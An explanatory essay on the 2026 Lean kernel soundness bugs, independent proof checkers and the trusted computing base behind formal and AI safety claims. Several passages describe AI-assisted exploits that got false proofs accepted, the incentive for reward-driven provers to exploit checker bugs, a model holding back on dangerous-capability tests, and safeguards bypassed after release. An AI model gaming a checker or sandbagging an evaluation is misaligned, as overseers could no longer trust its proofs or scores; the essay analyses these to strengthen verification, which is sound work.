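Patrick Hulin found the first of the summer's bugs with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers released a fix on July 22, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*.

A proof about even numbers might begin with "let n be even". In Lean, n is then a free variable, a temporary name with meaning only within that part of the proof. A finished definition must not contain one, because the assumption behind it no longer applies. The kernel enforced this rule for theorems and ordinary definitions, but not for "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs.

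To exploit the gap, an attacker needed a malicious metaprogram, which is a program that runs inside Lean and constructs proofs, running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the developers concluded that the bug gave attackers nothing new. The bug did not affect people who exported a proof to a file and checked it separately.

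### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, which has been open for nearly a century, is false. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd.

Kumar had produced the proof with AI assistance. Both the kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour later, according to their *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quoted by skybrian.

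The mistake concerned nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its objects. For example, a whole number is either 0 or the successor of another whole number. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type to replace "list of trees" and then checks the auxiliary type.

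Some types have a phantom parameter, which is an input that their contents never use. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped the phantom parameters, so it never checked what the user had supplied for them. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of False.

Lean's ordinary input system does check these expressions, so the exploit had to send its definition directly to the kernel. According to the postmortem, the bug was in the implementation, not in Lean's logic. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every Lean 4 version before 4.32.2 as affected.

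Nanoda did check the dropped expressions, but it had a different bug. A projection extracts one field from a structure, such as the first item of a pair, and nanoda did not verify that the projection named the right structure. Kumar's proof put an expression that exploited nanoda's bug where Lean's kernel never checked it. Brossard concluded that rechecking with an independent program was not sufficient against "this particular implementation flaw", but the proof needed a separate flaw in each program.

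Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug became known, so only users with an outdated nanoda were exposed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because AI models had recently become strong enough to find them.

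### The August fixes

The Collatz proof led to a wider review. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists 12 changes, including the two July fixes. Five of the changes fixed soundness bugs, one of which was in Lean's module system. Two of the five bugs, including the Collatz bug, could also mislead people who checked exported proofs with Lean's own kernel. Most of the other changes added precautions.

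Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. Two relied on bugs in the kernel's logic. The developers released fixes for all three on August 21, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*.

One case involved the kernel's cache of equal expressions. The kernel's equality test never reports different expressions as equal, but it sometimes misses expressions that are equal. It may therefore confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. After the first two tests, A and C were in the same group, so the third test succeeded when it would otherwise have failed.

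Mathematically, A does equal C, but the kernel's answer now depended on which tests it had run before. When someone defines an inductive type, the kernel generates an induction rule for it in several steps. A definition could be designed to make the same test fail in one step and succeed in another, which left parts of the rule inconsistent with each other. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a resulting rule whose type required four inputs while its computation supplied three. The developers replaced the groups with a plain list of the pairs already compared.

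The other bug was in how Lean's kernel distinguishes proofs from data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the kernel must not allow data to be extracted from a proof. If one proof of a statement contained the number 0 and another contained 1, their equality would give 0 = 1. The kernel therefore has to check whether an object is a proof before extracting a field from it. When it could not determine this, it treated the object as ordinary data and skipped the safeguard, when it should have rejected the expression.

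The kernel's code contained a second copy of this faulty check, which needed its own fix.

### Below and beside the kernel

Selsam's third bug was in the software that runs the kernel. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory and releases the object when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion references it started again from zero. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to make the kernel read released memory and thereby obtain a proof of False. The repaired runtime never releases an object whose counter overflows.

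The same release updated GMP, the library Lean uses to calculate with very large whole numbers, from version 6.1.2 to 6.3.0 in Lean's portable Linux builds. Versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. The developers also made the kernel reject numbers that take up more than 128 MB (over 300 million digits), so that it stays within the range where GMP is well tested.

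A smaller or better-designed kernel could have had either problem, as long as it used the same runtime or library.

Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports a fault outside Lean's kernel. The security company found it while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. The kernel uses a logical definition of a function that extracts part of a text, but Lean also has a faster compiled version. When the function was used to extract one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The company combined these two results to get a contradiction, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from it in a few lines.

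This works only if the proof uses native evaluation, which makes the kernel accept the result of compiled code without checking it. Lean records this as an extra axiom, an assumption used without proof. Lean's editor still showed the blue check marks for an accepted proof, so a user had to list the proof's axioms to notice the extra one. The developers corrected the memory error behind the fault in about three hours and the remaining disagreement within five days.

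### What the other checkers caught

Lean can export a proof to a file that other programs can check. The best known of these programs, besides nanoda, is lean4lean, a version of Lean's kernel written in Lean.

| Fault | Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters (Collatz) | Accepted the proof | Had no such gap, but a separate bug let the proof through | Had the same gap |
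| Memory of equal expressions | Accepted the proof | Rejected it | Rejected it |
| Confusing proofs with data | Accepted the proof | Accepted it too | Probably not affected |
| Overflowing counter | Accepted the proof | Not affected | Runs on the same Lean runtime |

Neither alternative checker, lean4lean or Nanoda, would have caught every bug. According to the postmortem quoted by skybrian, lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Nanoda's mistake about proofs and data is more worrying because Nanoda is a separate implementation in a different language, yet both it and the official kernel accepted the same bogus proof.

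The Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and the postmortem argues from this that checking with an independent kernel "still works". But the developers later fixed a bug that had let a single bogus proof get past this kind of check.

### Do several checkers multiply confidence?

Several checkers, like several tests for a dangerous ability, multiply confidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Running several versions of a program and comparing their answers is called N-version programming, which dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Cost limited its use to safety-critical systems, but AI models have now made extra versions cheap.

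*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

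The versions were individually very reliable. Of these, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Instead, they did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed together.

In the published figures, the average version failed on about 700 inputs, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on fewer than one input on average. Adding a second version therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 54, which is a large improvement but much less than the factor of about 1,900 expected under independence.

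Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people got them wrong in the same way. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, rounding makes it give wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one student also overlooked that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults occurred in at least two programs.

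The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem, so Knight and Leveson did not claim that their results apply elsewhere. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticisms misrepresented their work. Butler and Finelli argue more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs, because joint failures would be too rare to measure.

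Multiplying the checkers' failure rates is even less reliable when someone is attacking them. Knight and Leveson used random inputs, but the Collatz proof was constructed to trigger a bug in each checker. If an attacker can find a bug in each checker and combine them in one proof, both checkers will fail on that proof, however rarely either fails by accident. The second checker then helps by making the attack take more work.

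### 36 kernels and 277 tests

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that compares Lean checkers. In late November 2026 it listed 36, including ones written in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. It runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable, and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

Version 4.35.0 of the official Lean kernel gave the right answer on all 247 tests that have one. Nanoda and Lean4lean accepted none of the invalid proofs. Lean4lean failed to accept seven valid ones, but this is less dangerous than accepting an invalid proof. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof.

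Their mistakes overlapped, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof, a test involving nested inductive types. These six include two pairs of variants, each pair from a single project, so they represent four separate projects: nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean and metalean. In the versions with the most comparable records, these accepted 2, 2, 3 and 5 invalid proofs. If those mistakes had fallen at random among the 97 tests, the chance that all four would share one would be about 1 in 15,000. But the tests are not equally difficult, and some developers may have borrowed ideas or code from each other. Either would explain the overlap and undermine the claim that the checkers are independent.

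A perfect score shows that a checker resists known attacks. Many of the tests are based on bugs found in earlier versions of the official kernel or of nanoda, so both programs have already been fixed to pass them. In one of the older cases, nanoda was supposed to compare the induction rules in a file with rules it had derived, but it compared the file's rules with themselves, so they always matched.

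The Arena's grader cannot distinguish a nanoda crash from a rejection, so it counts both as rejections, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*. In earlier results in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, an experimental program derived from nanoda received credit for rejecting a false proof. But its error message shows that it stopped at the first line, before examining the proof, because the file lacked a field it expected.

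The Arena's results are more encouraging for proofs written in good faith. One of its tests is a 5.9 GB export of all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and 25 of the checkers accept all of it. The bugs of 2026 required deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt results that mathematicians proved honestly.

### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes between honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which are designed to deceive. It classifies all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For an honest proof, the check marks in the editor and a look at the list of axioms are usually enough. For a malicious one, it recommends the tool Comparator.

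The Lean developers wrote Comparator for a mathematics competition between AI systems. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, the person who wants the proof first writes the theorem in a "challenge" file, and the other party supplies a "solution" file. Comparator then works as follows:

1. It builds the solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps malicious code away from the rest of the computer.
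2. It exports the resulting proof to a file.
3. It checks that the theorem in the solution is the same as in the challenge, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel, outside the sandbox, and through nanoda as well if the user requests it.

The July 22 bug could not get past this procedure because the bug depended on code running alongside the kernel. The axiom check stops the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Collatz bug got through because the flaw survived in the exported file.

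With nanoda switched on, the user only has to assume that at least one of the two kernels is correct, not necessarily Lean's. Even this weaker assumption failed in August, when both kernels accepted a bogus proof. The user also has to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. The sandbox that Comparator uses had a known vulnerability, and the recommended command includes a workaround until a new version of Linux fixes it.

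A kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the challenge file is the one its author meant. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a solver that must state whether a conjecture is true or false and prove its answer. The solver could define its answer as the conjecture itself. It would then only have to prove that the conjecture is true exactly when the conjecture is true. That proof would be valid but would not show whether the conjecture is true. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of such answers, possibly by a person.

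### Why AI-written proofs raise the stakes

Until recently, few people had a reason to attack a proof assistant. Its users wanted true theorems, and a mathematician who found a kernel bug would normally report it. In a December discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) warned that an AI system might exploit quirks of Lean, or even a true soundness bug, to make a proof look believable, though he added that this had been rare so far.

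An AI system that is rewarded whenever the kernel accepts its proof has an incentive to exploit bugs in the kernel, the same incentive that leads agents to game benchmarks. A bug that makes the kernel accept an invalid proof earns the same reward as a valid proof, and may be easier to find if the theorem is hard or false. The system can also try as many inputs as its budget allows.

People are also less likely to notice a false proof when the result looks routine. The Collatz proof attracted scrutiny because it claimed to settle a famous problem, but nobody would read every line of a proof that a piece of software never leaks a password. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits, and a proof that long is believable only because a kernel has checked it.

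### Faster repairs or a smaller kernel

De Moura responded to the Collatz bug by saying that "this is going to keep happening", because AI models are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels. On this view, the answer is to let people attack the kernel openly, quickly fix the bugs they find, and add further checks. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* promises more testing and more independent checkers.

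The developers have followed that plan. Between July 22 and August 21, they fixed eight soundness bugs, including the ones in the module system and the runtime. They also made the kernel check the induction rules it generates, which it had previously accepted without checking. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes this as an extra layer of defense. The check would have stopped the bug in the memory of equal expressions even if nobody had found the cause.

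Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, gives a different response in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on the blog Machine Logic. He says he is not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, but he objects that Lean's kernel does too much. The faults of 2026 fit that objection well, since they occurred in the translation of nested types, the generation of induction rules, a cache and a library for fast arithmetic. A kernel that left these jobs to outside tools and checked only the simple steps they produced would have fewer places for such mistakes.

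HOL Light, a proof assistant known for its very small kernel, shows that this design is possible, but it has drawbacks. A participant in a Hacker News discussion pointed out that HOL Light only has to produce theorems. Other systems save each proof as a file that can be rechecked later, and those files could become enormous if the kernel accepted only the simplest steps. Rocq, and probably Lean, also use proofs that contain programs meant to run efficiently. Removing these features from the kernel would simplify it but could make large proofs too slow to check.

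Independent checkers rely on exported proofs, so the feature that makes Lean's kernel larger also provides part of its protection. A smaller kernel could be combined with more testing. The number of new bugs AI models find with similar effort over the next few years will be better evidence for de Moura's approach than the number fixed in one summer. If each round of testing still finds several proofs of False, the kernel is too complicated to repair one fault at a time.

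## How large is the trusted computing base behind a safety claim?

Even if the kernel has no bugs, other parts also have to work for a safety claim to be true. The table lists the trusted computing base for three kinds of claim.

| Layer | "This classifier is robust here" | "This program is proved correct" | "This model is below the danger threshold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The region of inputs and the property | The theorem and its assumptions about the network, disk and users | The threshold, the tasks, and the limits on time and computing power |
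| Parser | Reads the VNN-LIB file | Turns the written theorem into the one the kernel checks | Reads the task files and the model's answers |
| Export | Converts the trained network to ONNX | Turns the proved code into a program that runs | Loads the model into the software that serves it |
| Verifier or harness | The verifier | The kernel and the scripts that call it | The harness, the grader and the simulated environment |
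| Solver | Often Gurobi | In some systems, unless a kernel rechecks its results | None, but often a judge model |
| Numerical library | PyTorch, CUDA or MATLAB | A library for large whole numbers | The code for success rates and confidence intervals |
| Compiler and operating system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware | Usually a graphics card and its driver | Usually an ordinary processor | Many graphics cards and their drivers |
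| Human reading | What UNSAT means, and for which region | The theorem and the axioms behind the check mark | Whether a low score reflects low ability |

Nobody seems to have counted all the code behind any of these kinds of claim. The list of tools in the 2026 competition shows what a count for a neural network verifier would have to include. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN runs on PyTorch and on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its graphics cards, and needs Gurobi for some benchmarks. CORA and NNV need MATLAB. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a graphics card. PyRAT, Gurobi and MATLAB are closed source, so outsiders could not do the count. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes a mature verifier as a complex multi-platform library that would be close to infeasible to prove correct directly.

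The lower layers do fail occasionally. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about estimating very small risks, gives two examples. The 1993 Intel Pentium, which was in 3 to 5 million computers, made mistakes in floating-point arithmetic. A search routine in Java's standard libraries had a bug that appeared only with very large lists, and programmers took nine years to find it.

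The third claim also depends on trusting the model itself, which the table leaves out. A verifier does not have to trust the network it examines, but a model that recognizes a test for dangerous abilities and holds back can make the claim false. Testers also have to assume that their prompts resemble the ones the model will receive later. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

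The last layer is human reading, which software can only partly help with. A careful reader could have spotted the extra axiom in the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which worked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, according to Trail of Bits. But Openwall (2026) reports that the exploit behind the false Collatz disproof depended on no axioms at all, so a reader could not have caught it that way.

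### The specification format

The parser is easy to forget because it only reads the specification file and passes the contents to the verifier. But if it misreads the file, the verifier proves the wrong property.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* why this was a real risk under version 1.0 of the format. That version had no formal grammar, so the teams' separate parsers accepted incompatible variants. It also numbered all the inputs in a single list (X0, X1, X2...), even if the network took an image, so someone had to decide whether the numbers ran along the rows or down the columns. Most Python libraries store a table row by row, while MATLAB stores it column by column. If the parser of a MATLAB-based verifier used the wrong order, the verifier would produce a valid proof of robustness around a scrambled image.

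Version 1.0 also did not let users specify whether they meant real or floating-point numbers. It allowed only one network per query, so to compare two networks, users had to merge their files first, and the verifier checked a merged file that nobody deployed.

Version 2.0 fixes most of this. A query begins with the format version and then declares each network with its number type and the shape of its inputs and outputs. The third value in the first row of an input is now written X[0,2], so the order is unambiguous. Roy and colleagues formalized the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda to check that it is consistent. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main ranking had a version in the new format. However, the tools fell back on version 1.0 whenever they did not recognize something, so the old parsers are still part of the trusted computing base.

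Even a clear specification refers to a network, whose format is less clear. ONNX has no formally defined meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes convolution, the central operation of most image classifiers, in a single sentence saying that it takes an input and a filter and computes the output. For details of some other operations, it refers readers to libraries such as PyTorch. Roy and colleagues avoid the problem by listing what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each file represents, and defining VNN-LIB in terms of that list. Somebody still has to supply these details for ONNX. A working group began defining part of the format in 2024 and had not announced a release date by 2026.

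### The code around the network

Companies rarely use a neural network alone. Other code scales its inputs, turns its outputs into actions and connects it to a larger system. In Komendantskaya's example, a network controls the acceleration of a car that is following another car. If the car can brake at a rate B and is closing in at speed v, it needs a gap of more than v²/2B to avoid a collision. At 20 meters per second and a braking rate of 5 meters per second squared, that is 40 meters.

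Showing that the car never collides takes three proofs:

1. The network always brakes at least as hard as B when the gap is longer than v²/2B.
2. This remains true after the surrounding code has scaled the measurements to numbers between −1 and 1 and scaled the answer back.
3. A car that brakes this way does not hit the one in front.

A neural network verifier supplies only the first proof. A scaling mistake can undermine it, just as a mix-up between imperial and metric units destroyed a Mars probe in 1999. If the sensor reports feet and the code is written for meters, the software processes a 15-meter gap as 49 meters and treats it as safe at a speed that requires 40. The third proof also assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, which checking code cannot establish.

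### Bugs in systems that had been proved correct

Ordinary software offers better evidence about which layers fail, because researchers have been proving programs correct for longer. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet (34,000 lines of code), Verdi (54,000) and Chapar (20,000). Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a computer-checked proof that the copies stay consistent. The researchers read the code, tested it with lost and duplicated messages, and found 16 bugs.

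| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erases its old backup before it has safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Specification | 2 | A test checks a condition that is always true at that point |
| The proved protocols | 0 | – |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. They came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's developers, for example, assumed that a server would always receive a client's request in one piece, but the operating system may deliver it in several.

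The bugs in the tools are more troubling for a safety claim, since they could make a false proof look real. IronFleet's package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on starting. The verifier printed two messages, one with the number of errors it had found and another about the crash. The build tool read only the first, which listed zero errors, and built the program. It would have accepted any program this way, including one that asserted a falsehood. Separately, when a user interrupted the verifier on Linux or macOS, it reported that the files were verified.

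One of the specification bugs is disputed. Networks sometimes deliver the same message twice, and IronFleet's servers ignored the copies, but its specification did not require them to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the servers no longer ignored duplicates, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider duplicate handling part of the guarantee. Whether or not the omission counts as a bug, a user who assumed that "proved correct" covered duplicate messages would have been wrong.

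The researchers searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for errors in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to program, and found none. Four widely used systems without proofs had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year, although those systems are larger and have many more users. The difference is plausible because an error in proved code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a second error that happens to hide it.

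All 16 bugs were at the edges of the proved code, in parts that typically had only a few hundred lines. That is encouraging, because parts this small are feasible to test, and the researchers' own testing tools could detect 13 of the bugs. But the study covered only three research prototypes, and it left out the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so it does not show that those layers were free of bugs.

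### A compression library with a proof

A test in April 2026 had a similar result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes using an AI agent based on Claude to attack the version of zlib that ten other AI agents had built in Lean. That version came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be proved. The agent ran 16 programs that feed altered files to software, and they made more than 105 million attempts in about 19 hours.

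They found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they found two bugs. One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file includes a figure for the size of its contents, and the library reserved that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a listed content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

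The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. The sum has to fit in 64 bits, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, it wraps around to 23. The runtime then reads the data into a 23-byte buffer and overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. All versions of Lean 4 up to then had this bug.

In bumbledraven's *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a Hacker News discussion, readers objected to the post's title because the proved part had no bug. They have a point, and the post's author also calls the absence of errors there the remarkable result. One reader identified a deeper gap, which is that the theorem covers only data the library itself has compressed, but an attacker can send the decompressor a file that never went through the compressor. The version of the theorem that Lean (2026) presented in June replaced the gigabyte limit with a maximum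 size chosen by the caller, but it still had this gap.

The zlib agents wrote their code in Lean from the start, but proofs about existing programs need more layers. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe how their company checks cryptographic code written in Rust. One set of tools translates the code into Lean, a second supplies the mathematical definitions, and AI systems write the proofs. The kernel checks the proofs, but it cannot check whether the translated code behaves like the original or whether the definitions are the right ones.

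### When the checking is likelier to fail than the system

Suppose a developer reports that the chance of a disaster is one in a million. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance if the argument behind the figure is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the claimed risk is 10⁻⁶, the chance that the tools are wrong is 10⁻³, and the risk of disaster in that case is 10⁻². The total is

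10⁻⁶ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

which is 11 times the claimed risk. About nine-tenths of it comes from the chance that the tools are wrong. A better proof would hardly help, because even if the developer lowered the claimed risk to 10⁻⁹, the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. If the claimed risk had been 10%, on the other hand, the correction would be too small to matter. The formula therefore matters most for the strongest guarantees.

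An error in the argument could mean that the true risk is higher or lower than claimed, but Ord and colleagues point out that when the claimed risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They argue that a guarantee can still be good enough even though every argument has some chance of being flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces that chance. The two arguments don't have to be completely independent. If a second check reduced undetected failures by a factor of 54, as the average second program did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the total in the example would fall from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

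The chance that an argument is flawed is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues start from how often people make mistakes in similar work. According to a statistical model they cite, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases. From these rates, Ord and colleagues consider one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess. Longer arguments are more likely to contain a mistake. A safety analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk of destroying the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Even if each step had only a 10⁻⁴ chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

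That analysis was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions have not destroyed the Earth, and if they had, nobody would be here to observe it. Two researchers noticed the flaw only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, so the conclusion still held.

For verifiers, test results are more direct evidence, but they cannot yet support a figure like 10⁻³. PyRAT gave no false proofs when Zhou and colleagues tested it on 186 hidden counterexamples. Even if each were a fair test, this would only rule out a rate above about 1.6%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 10⁻³ would take about 3,000 such tests without a failure. The share of accepted claims that are false is lower than the rate in such a test, since most networks that reach a verifier may have the property. If 10% of them lack it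 and the verifier wrongly passes 1.6% of those, then about 0.18% of the accepted claims are false.

The risk of disaster when the tools are wrong is even harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that there is very little evidence to base an estimate on. For a neural network, this risk depends on the kind of error and on who is looking for it. A false certificate caused by rounding may fail on only one input, which nobody ever encounters by accident. But anyone who knew about the pixel in the corner could trigger the backdoor that Zombori and colleagues hid from MIPVerify.

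*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on the risks of AI, defends the use of rough numbers. It argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested and have to come from expert judgment, and that there is no alternative to using them when a decision has to be made. People who disagree can at least use the formula to see which number they disagree about.

### Guaranteed safe AI

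Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which aims to give much stronger assurance for advanced AI than testing can. It has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

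This would replace the AI system with the world model in the trusted computing base. Nobody would need to trust the AI system or understand how it works, because the verifier checks what it does. The world model can range from a black-box simulator learned from data to a description that experts have audited, or even one proved consistent with the laws of physics. In the example of the two cars, the world model includes the assumption that the front car keeps a constant speed.

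The main criticism is that nobody can build a good enough world model for the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but that check did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

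Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

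*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model need only be a sound overapproximation, not an exact description. This means that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model might predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Similarly, a better model of the two cars would let the front car brake at any rate up to a physical limit. The reply also suggests guarantees for short periods, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down, and a monitor that switches to a simpler backup system when events depart from the model.

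A commenter on Dickson's post objects that he attacks a stronger claim than the one proposed. The commenter says the proposal was to check narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesizer can make certain known pathogens. A narrower specification needs a simpler world model and is much more feasible to check, but it leaves more of the danger outside the proof. In this example, the guarantee would not cover a new pathogen.

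The reply did not persuade the critics. One of them commented that it is "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. The same critic calls monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

The formula shows why it would not be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world model leaves out something important, and a 1% risk of disaster if it does. The overall risk is at least 10⁻³, however low a risk the verifier proves. A monitor that prevented nine in ten of those disasters would cut that minimum to 10⁻⁴, but improving the verifier would not reduce it. The critics are right about pathogens and other dangers that depend on human bodies or societies, since nobody has a sound model of either. The proposal is more promising for machines in surroundings that engineers can measure and limit, such as the two cars. There,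 a monitor can also detect in time that the model is wrong.

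## Can a small checker replace trust in a large verifier?

The two verifiers that shared the pooling bug, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each have about 20,000 lines of code, according to Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025). Nobody has to trust all of that code if the verifier also produces a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Factoring 8,051 takes some work, for example, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97, without knowing how it was found. A bug in the verifier can still waste time or produce an invalid certificate, but it cannot make a false claim pass unless the checker fails too.

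A SAT verdict has a certificate, its counterexample, but no single input can prove an UNSAT verdict. Nobody knows how to write a short certificate for every UNSAT verdict. Isac and colleagues point out that a method for doing so would prove that NP = coNP, which is an open question in computer science, and that the method may not exist. A certificate that is simple to check can therefore be very large.

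### Adding constraints up to a contradiction

Suppose a solver reports that no x and y satisfy these three constraints:

x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1, y ≥ 0.5.

To check this, write the last two in the same direction as the first, as −x ≤ −1 and −y ≤ −0.5. Then add all three. The variables cancel on the left, and the right side is 1 − 1 − 0.5, which leaves

0 ≤ −0.5.

That is false, so the three constraints cannot all hold.

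The constraints usually have to be multiplied by different numbers before the variables cancel. If the third constraint were written as 2y ≥ 1, the multipliers would be 2, 2 and 1, and the sum would be 0 ≤ −1. This list of multipliers is a Farkas certificate. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The multiplier for an inequality can't be negative, because that would reverse the inequality, but the multiplier for an equation can have either sign.

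Finding the multipliers can take a solver a lot of computation. Checking them takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison with zero.

### Marabou's proof trees

Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou in 2022 and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that produced them. Each certificate is a tree in which each fork is a case split and each leaf shows why its case is impossible, usually with a Farkas certificate.

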